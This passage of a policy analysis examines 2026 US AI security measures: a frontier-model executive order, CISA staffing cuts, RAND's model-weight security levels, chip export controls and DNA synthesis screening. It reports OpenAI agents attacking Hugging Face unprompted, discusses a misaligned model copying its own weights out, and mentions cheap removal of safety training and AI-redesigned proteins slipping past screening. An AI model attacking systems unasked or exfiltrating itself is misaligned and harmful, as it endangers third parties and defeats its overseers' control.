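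Trump signed the order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The main change gave the government 30 days instead of 90 to examine a model before others received it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks calling the cut a "game changer", because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The leaked draft had already ruled out compulsory licensing, but that had not saved it. This suggests that delay was the more important objection, which fits the rival explanation that cost decides what passes.

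Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Senate a different account, saying that only the deadline for setting up a new office had changed. Democratic Senator Mark Warner told him the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft Warner had seen, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Sacks's comments and press reports of the earlier draft don't support Bessent's account.

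The table shows the main provisions of the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| Provision | Who leads | Deadline | Does it oblige AI companies to do anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian government systems | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July | No, the directives bind federal agencies |
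| A clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair | The Treasury | 2 July | No |
| A classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities | The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | 1 August | No |
| Government access to qualifying models for up to 30 days | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August | No |
| Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | The Attorney General | None | Nothing new, since it relies on existing criminal law |

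Classified benchmarking is the process in the third row. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects the military's own, tests how good a model is at hacking. Its director then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House and other agencies. If it is, the developer may let the government use it for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and the developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners, which might include a power company or a large bank, would then look for flaws in their own systems before the model's wider release, much as partners do under Project Glasswing.

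The order has no criteria for choosing the partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that this lets officials favour some organisations over others, and that an organisation they leave out may be less prepared for new attacks. The order also provides no new money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the White House budget office has to look for existing grant programmes with funds to spare.

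Several risks fall outside the order. The NSA's process measures only hacking ability, so a model that deceived its users or could design pathogens would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. The instruction to prosecutors covers anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which implies that a person is behind the break-in. There may be no such person if an AI agent attacks a company without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did to the AI company Hugging Face that July. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order gives no new rights to consumers or people harmed by AI.

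Tests of hacking ability give officials some evidence about the risk of losing control of a model, since it would need many of the same skills to copy itself to other machines, but they don't show whether it would try to. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody inside or outside government can yet certify a model as safe against the worst fears about loss of control. It also cites a report that the government would examine only the most advanced American models and exempt cheaper ones.

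Critics have focused on how the government uses its discretion. Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August, roughly on time, but have kept it secret. Neither officials nor the companies have to publish results or even admit that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has nevertheless said that the company submitted Astra. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

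In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) makes the most specific proposal. She accepts that the government can reasonably review such models before release, but wants published thresholds, fixed timelines and someone to hold accountable. Her precedent is export control. For decades, officials have published the encryption strength, in bits, that requires a licence, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could do the same for AI by listing the hacking abilities that trigger a review. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also says the order leaves the definition of a covered model open.

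De Mooy doubts that the system is voluntary in practice. In the two months after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to keep Anthropic's most advanced models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI restricted the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. She thinks the companies probably cooperate because resisting would hurt them more. If so, the order works somewhat like a licensing system despite its promise not to create one, and opponents had reason to fear hidden licensing.

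### From discovery to installed patch

This support makes people safer only once somebody installs a patch. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, a free program that many other products use to play and convert video. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic announces Project Glasswing* reports that this flaw has now been patched, along with a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. A repaired version of FFmpeg therefore exists, but several more people may have to act before it reaches a particular computer, such as one that plays ultrasound recordings in a small hospital.

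The first delay may come while the maintainers of the program's code, who are often volunteers, confirm that a reported flaw is real, write or check a patch, and make sure that it doesn't break anything else. AI can send them reports much faster than they can read them, and several AI systems may report the same flaw. If the contest results for C are a guide, AI is less reliable at repairing flaws in FFmpeg, which is largely written in C. Anthropic's $4 million in donations could help maintainers, but its $100 million in credits pays mainly for searching for more flaws.

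Next, every company that has built FFmpeg into a product has to notice the new version, test it and send its own update to customers. Some of these companies no longer support the product or no longer exist. The hospital then has to install the update. A large hospital has staff for this and spare machines to use in the meantime, but a small one may have a single technician and a device that it can't switch off during the day, or whose maker forbids software changes. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get better tools. Biometric Update notes that the order does not address whether these organisations have the staff to run the tools.

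The new federal clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is supposed to speed up the early stages. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline in the order, and said it was already working. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes a plan in which Gold Eagle stops different groups from scanning for the same flaws, checks that reports are genuine, and has engineers from government and industry decide what to fix first. This should spare maintainers some duplicate and false reports.

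Gold Eagle does much less for the hospital, because it coordinates repairs and can't order a company to make one (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the programme to help organisations decide which patches matter most. Gold Eagle also relies on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats, which was due to expire that September. A senior official said that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

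The US government does give binding orders to its own agencies. On 10 June CISA issued a directive that changed how civilian agencies must rank flaws for repair, so that they no longer rely mainly on a fixed severity score. According to Biometric Update, this is the clearest enforceable result of Trump's order so far. The directive doesn't apply outside the federal government.

The European Union has put more of the duty on manufacturers through its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, well before Mythos Preview. Under the act, companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU must report flaws that attackers are already using, starting in September 2026. From December 2027, they must also provide security updates throughout a product's support period. The British government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring data centres and large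 IT service providers under security rules. In July 2026, the British and Dutch cyber centres joined CISA, the NSA and a Japanese agency in publishing guidance, which Inside Privacy connects with wider efforts to coordinate the disclosure of flaws.

The European law is useful evidence for the broad-motive argument because it passed despite imposing real costs on industry, and it was justified by the threat from ordinary hackers. But the EU regulates products more readily than the United States does, so the same duty might well fail in Congress. The law also leaves owners to install the updates, and a hospital that keeps a machine for 20 years may still be using it after any support period ends.

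### CISA's budget and staff

CISA is the agency that helps civilian organisations with this last step. It advises state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators, and protects the civilian parts of the federal government. If cyber defence were always popular with politicians, we would expect CISA to have grown as AI models got better at hacking.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). For the 2026 budget, the administration asked Congress to reduce CISA from about 3,732 funded positions to 2,649 and cut its funding by nearly $500 million, Federal News Network (2025) reported. Members of both parties objected. For 2027, the administration asked for a smaller reduction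 of 867 positions, which would leave 2,865. Reported figures for the 2027 funding cut range from $360 million in MeriTalk to as much as $707 million in Axios. Some of the 867 positions are presumably vacant already, given how many people have left.

The proposed cuts would partly affect the people a small hospital might call for help. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 2027 budget request would cut $42 million from CISA's regional operations and reduce training for infrastructure operators. The part of the agency that hunts for intruders and manages vulnerabilities would lose $15.2 million.

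The reason seems to have little to do with AI or the cost of cybersecurity. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president associates CISA with its former director, Chris Krebs, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election, which Trump lost. Sen. Warner worries that the administration is deliberately punishing the agency for that work (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), while the administration says it is returning CISA to its original mission.

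Neither explanation of why measures succeed accounts well for the cuts to CISA. Fear of hackers did not protect the agency, and companies had little to gain from weakening it, since it mostly offers them free help. A popular purpose evidently doesn't guarantee support for the institution that serves it. Congress's objections had limited effect because employees could take a buyout and leave without a budget vote.

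Mythos Preview may have partly changed the administration's mind. By May 2026 CISA's acting director was telling employees that the agency planned to hire again, and the executive order gave it new work. In an August letter to Congress's audit office, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) complained that "little is known" about how the losses had affected CISA's services, or whether it was hiring people with the right skills.

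In November, intruders broke into systems at the FBI, the CIA and the Treasury, which houses Gold Eagle. Trump had also dismissed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who had introduced the programme to the press, and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former Unilever security chief. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports both events and notes that the Treasury did not reveal how the intruders got in, so outsiders cannot tell whether a larger CISA would have helped. At a House hearing in December, financial regulators told lawmakers they were doing everything they could to protect their systems. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, was unconvinced. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* quotes her promise that from January, Congress would no longer "turn a blind eye to cyber threats".

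## How well are AI models and chips guarded from rivals?

Two measures protect AI itself, while general cyber defence protects anyone who uses software. Developers can guard their model weights against copying, and governments can restrict exports of the chips needed to train and run models. Supporters of both measures appeal to fear of theft and especially to fear of China, which politicians in both American parties share. Both measures can be very expensive for the companies concerned, so they are a good test of how much a widely shared fear can achieve.

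### RAND's five security levels

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, and estimates that running a frontier model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, $78 million would pay for a stolen model to write more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

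RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
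|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on company servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them, two independent layers of defence |
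| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. This is true whether the culprit is a spy, an employee or the model itself. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt work.

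The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed most about the highest. Some believed SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Security specialists have since begun to work out what SL5 would involve. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their draft puts the weights in small enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and allows only approved code to run there. Large transfers between enclaves would have to go on encrypted disks, which might make training one model across several sites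 infeasible. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of choosing to.

The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against such a model overlap substantially with those against foreign states, but they leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to future versions. The broad-motive argument would predict that the shared defences come first. Chaver, who works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), likewise finds that security against "rogue AI" is very neglected and somewhat outside the policy Overton window.

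### What developers have achieved

Anthropic has promised protection against most thieves, but not the strongest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's "ASL-3" security standard, which covers theft by criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees. It covers state-backed hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic said at the time that it expected to need a higher standard to prevent theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

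In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company said that it was investing in stronger safeguards and that no leading developer had reached the required level of security.

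Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully met SL3. Her view fits Anthropic's admission about insiders, because a company at SL3 should be able to stop them.

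Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in February 2024 that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time employees in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time of his talk. If he and Rosen are both right, the leading companies have risen by less than one level in almost three years. Meanwhile, their models have become much more valuable to steal.

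Better protection of weights would not stop rivals from copying a model's abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. It can get those answers through ordinary customer accounts. In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes millions of requests sent through cloud services, resellers and proxies that hid where they came from. The agencies say the companies saved considerable time and money, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China rejects the accusations.

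Research ideas are harder to guard than weights or customer accounts. Limiting the data that leaves a building does little to protect an idea that one engineer can explain to another. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such ideas and notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

### Who pays to keep out a foreign state?

Companies have good commercial reasons to reach SL3. Their weights are valuable, and criminals who broke in could demand a ransom or sell what they found. Any well-run technology company would buy much of the protection SL3 requires anyway.

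Protection against the strongest states costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company that pays for it. As an invented example, suppose a company faces a 10% chance each year that a foreign state will steal its best model. The theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and preventing it would cost $1 billion a year. The company's expected saving is only 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million a year, so it would lose money by paying for protection. For society as a whole, the expected saving is $5.2 billion a year, more than five times the cost. Ladish makes the same argument about incentives. He thinks they may get some companies to SL4 but probably not to SL5, which he guesses would take about a third of an AI company's budget.

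Isolated networks and strict limits on staff access slow research by making it harder for engineers to try out ideas quickly, and a company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't. Rosen says these measures reduce competitiveness and have a real economic cost, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. Fear of rivals therefore gives a company reason both to protect its weights and to avoid security measures that would slow it down.

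A legal duty could remove the disadvantage, at least among American companies, by making all of them pay. But no law obliges a developer to reach any of RAND's levels. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Companies also lack some of what they would need, such as the ability to run government security clearances on employees or read classified assessments of who is trying to steal from them.

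The think tank IFP has proposed a national "sprint" to SL5, which it justifies by America's strategic advantage. That motive has very broad appeal in Washington, and hardly anyone defends leaving the weights exposed. Yet Chaver estimated, after what she called a relatively shallow investigation, that only about 120 people had done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against the gravest risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. Part of the delay is technical, since some SL5 equipment does not exist yet. But the missing equipment can't explain why the leading companies still fall short of SL3, and cost is a better explanation.

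### How chip export controls work

Chips are easier for a government to control than model weights, because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI chips, needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to export controlled chips to China. Officials normally refuse a licence under a "presumption of denial", but under case-by-case review they may approve a sale that meets their conditions.

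Chip controls could reduce AI risk in several ways. A developer with fewer chips takes longer to train a frontier model, so fewer companies will have dangerous capabilities at any one time. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run many copies. A government that knows where the chips are could more easily check whether another country was keeping a promise to limit AI training.

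Companies can get around export controls by smuggling chips or renting access to them. A Chinese AI company that cannot import a chip may be able to use it through a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. The controls also have to define which chips are too powerful, so a manufacturer can design one just below the limit.

### From controls to sales and back

The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 to limit their use by China's AI developers and armed forces. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for H20 sales to China, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration allowed H20 sales again a few months later.

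In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. A January rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that, among other conditions, sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold in the United States, and each shipment had to pass through the United States for independent testing and a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology.

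The Chinese government was less keen on the deal than Nvidia. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a chip. The buyers held back after guidance from Beijing, a source told Reuters, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Beijing wanted Chinese companies to use domestic chips. It also reportedly worried that the H200s contained hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States so that Washington could collect its share, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

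For much of 2026, Beijing was a bigger obstacle than Washington to Nvidia's sales of H200-generation chips to China. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under Chinese import licences that kept most of each company's allowance outside mainland China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thinks this was already too late for Nvidia, because Chinese chips had taken over the market. In the quarter to late October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, while around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

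Congress learned the scale of the approvals only in November. On the 19th, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", so the figures count chips the administration was willing to allow, not chips China received.

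By then Nvidia was in a scandal of its own. The New York Times had reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged an affair with the former executive on 8 November and resigned on the 12th. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded.

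The affair also drew attention to weak enforcement. The Times reported that Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. On 16 November it issued a rule against the renting loophole, requiring licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A week later it added Megaspeed to its list of companies subject to special export restrictions.

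### Chips in the defence bill

The scandal gave supporters of tighter controls an opportunity to get them into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). This annual bill sets American military policy and has passed every year for half a century, so legislators often attach proposals that might not get a vote alone. Three chip bills were candidates:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad.
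- The Chip Security Act would make companies track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would extend American controls to their companies if negotiations failed.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include all three in the final bill. As of 4 December, the final text was unpublished and neither chamber had passed it. Eastland writes that the OVERWATCH Act would impose a ban lasting at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips.

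The three provisions could still fail because of disputes unrelated to chips. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July by 219 to 206, almost entirely along party lines. That month, Senate Democrats blocked debate on their chamber's version, citing military action involving Iran and the bill's overall cost.

Congress had rejected a similar idea a year earlier. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for AI chips, but Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators left it out of the 2026 defence bill. The act's sponsor, Republican Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. Fear of China was widespread in both years, so it can't by itself explain the different results.

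The proposals had some support before the scandal. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that in January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for an earlier version of the OVERWATCH Act, which would have given Congress 30 days to block a licence. The balance of power changed in November, when Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, Nvidia became an awkward company to defend, and the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) adds that the White House contributed provisions on overseas data centres, although it did not endorse the bills. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened for proposals that had already been prepared.

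The cost to Nvidia had also fallen. Trump already opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, and the company had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue, so a law against the sales would mainly remove any hope of resuming them. The MATCH Act would be more costly for ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines and expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML would need American permission to service its restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

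Chip tracking became easier to support for a similar reason. Chaver says that IAPS first promoted the idea publicly, then Trump's AI plan mentioned it and Nvidia developed it as a feature. An industry group that includes Nvidia had warned that compulsory tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software. That makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking can't be done.

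### Rivalry as an argument against rules

Opponents of the chip bills also appeal to competition with China. In the Townhall opinion article *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that the bills would weaken the American companies needed to "win the AI race". He compares them to a measure he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business.

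The same argument can be used against regulating AI developers. If the United States must stay ahead of China, a law that makes an American company delay a model for testing seems to help its Chinese competitors. Trump used this reasoning in 2025 when he demanded that federal rules override state AI laws, writing that the country needed "only One Rulebook" to keep its lead in AI. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that negotiators left the override out of the same defence bill that omitted the GAIN AI Act. Appeals to rivalry with China therefore failed that year to secure either limits on chip sales or the removal of state rules.

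A politician who mainly fears losing to China can consistently support chip controls and oppose audits, because the controls slow China's developers while audits slow America's. Such a politician wants American models guarded from rivals and released quickly. Fear that criminals will misuse a model, by contrast, is a reason to want it tested before release, whichever country it comes from.

### Do chip controls reduce risk or sharpen the race?

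The case for controls rests largely on the value of a lead. If an American developer is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival, it can spend three months testing a new model and still release it six months ahead. If the rival catches up, by buying better chips or stealing the model's weights, the developer can no longer run those tests without falling behind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that stolen weights could wipe out years of advantage and intensify the race.

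Critics reply that controls encourage China to build what it can't buy. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall, though shipment figures don't measure how powerful the chips are. Much of this growth came after Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 and while Beijing was holding it back, so looser controls did not prevent it. The 2022 controls may have convinced Beijing that it needed its own chips, but it might have pursued them anyway if it wanted technological independence. Supporters of the MATCH Act can also answer that China would find it harder to replace Nvidia without foreign machinery.

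Controls may also make cooperation harder. If China's leaders believe the United States wants to keep them permanently behind, they have a reason to develop AI faster and to distrust any American proposal for joint limits. When American officials complained about distillation, Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if Washington used the complaints to contain Chinese developers (Tom's Hardware, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The threat isn't evidence of a faster race, but it shows how Beijing might interpret further restrictions.

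There is better evidence that controls can slow Chinese developers than that controls make AI safer. They could keep dangerous capabilities from the Chinese armed forces for a time, and many legislators may consider that enough reason to support them. But controls do not directly reduce the risk from a misaligned American model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. A longer American lead would reduce that risk only if developers used some of the extra time to proceed more cautiously, which none of the three chip bills requires.

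## How far has DNA synthesis screening got?

The United States still does not require every DNA supplier to screen its orders, even though screening has a popular motive and little opposition, including from the companies that would have to do it. Chip controls also had a popular motive, but they faced a rich opponent.

In mid-November 2026, there was still no US law requiring DNA synthesis screening, a gap advocates had complained about in the summer. On 5 November the White House issued a national screening policy with real penalties, but it applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for life-sciences research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the policy came 15 months after its deadline and will not be in full force until October 2027.

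### How a company checks an order

A researcher who needs a gene sends a company the sequence as a text file. The company builds the molecule from nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and posts it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, describe how screening grew from a few companies' own software into a protocol that an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), announced in 2009. It works roughly like this:

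1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those, since different DNA can produce the same protein.
2. If the software finds a match, an expert examines it and decides whether the order is really worrying.
3. The company checks who the customer is and looks for the name on government lists. For a dangerous sequence, it also confirms that the customer works at a genuine laboratory and asks what the DNA is for.
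4. The company fills the order or refuses it. It keeps a record for eight years and can report a suspicious customer to the FBI.

Many matches are false alarms. Vaccinia, the virus in smallpox vaccine, is so similar to the smallpox virus that a search for one may flag the other. Short sequences are harder to screen because they are more likely to resemble something dangerous by chance. The 2010 US guidance recommended that companies detect dangerous stretches as short as 200 nucleotides, while the new policy requires suppliers to screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more.

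Screening looks for sequences that resemble known threats, so it can miss a protein that AI tools have redesigned to have an unfamiliar sequence but the same function. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through screening software that DNA companies use, which missed many of them. After patches, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their function. The team ran the test entirely on computers, so it doesn't show how many of the variants would have been harmful.

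In September 2025, scientists published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, these genomes were still similar enough to natural ones for existing screening to recognise them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that an AI design may not work, and that someone has to make and test it to find out. The main argument for screening is that nearly everyone who wants to make a digital design into a physical one needs synthetic DNA.

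Some supporters of screening are unsure how long it will stay effective. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, which runs a DNA security programme. They report that new ways of assembling genomes from short pieces make gene-length screening insufficient by itself, and that many current protocols may need patches to cope with AI agents. They remain optimistic, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became much less robust.

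### Twenty years of guidance

The risk was public knowledge long before modern AI. In 2002, scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December, a US federal advisory board recommended compulsory common screening standards and said federally funded researchers should have to buy from suppliers that complied.

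Officials chose voluntary guidance instead. Epstein and colleagues explain that guidance was easier to update than a law and needed no new regulator. The health department published it in 2010. The White House began a review in 2018, but it soon lapsed. The department resumed the work in 2020 and finished it in 2023.

AI policy then helped turn the guidance into a requirement. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which adopted the funding condition more than 17 years after the board proposed it. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was to start on 26 April 2025 and cover sequences of at least 200 nucleotides. The second, planned for October 2026, would have lowered the minimum to 50 nucleotides.

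President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the screening framework's first stage was supposed to begin, he told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with stronger enforcement and a way to cover privately funded research. His AI Action Plan that July also treated screening as a critical safeguard, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. But the 90 days passed without a replacement, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticizes the May order for leaving the old framework's status uncertain when it was meant to strengthen oversight.

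A standard requiring companies to screen for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences was due on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported on 2 October that companies were still waiting for the guidance the government had promised on how to apply the standard.

The November policy is stricter than what it replaced. Grantees may buy only from certified suppliers, whose screening software the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must verify. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, whereas the old system largely relied on companies' own assurances. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault. The policy also requires benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a laboratory,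 to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

The size of this gap is uncertain. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. Suppliers that serve customers both with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private buyers have little reason to start.

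Screening that covers three-quarters of customers removes less than three-quarters of the risk, because attackers can choose a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen perfectly and two don't screen at all. The eight would stop 80% of attackers who picked a supplier at random, but none who knew which two to use. Monrad and colleagues therefore want more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and policies that keep attackers unsure which companies don't.

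Other governments have taken different positions, which Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare:

| Place | Position | Who must screen |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody, as the guidance is voluntary |
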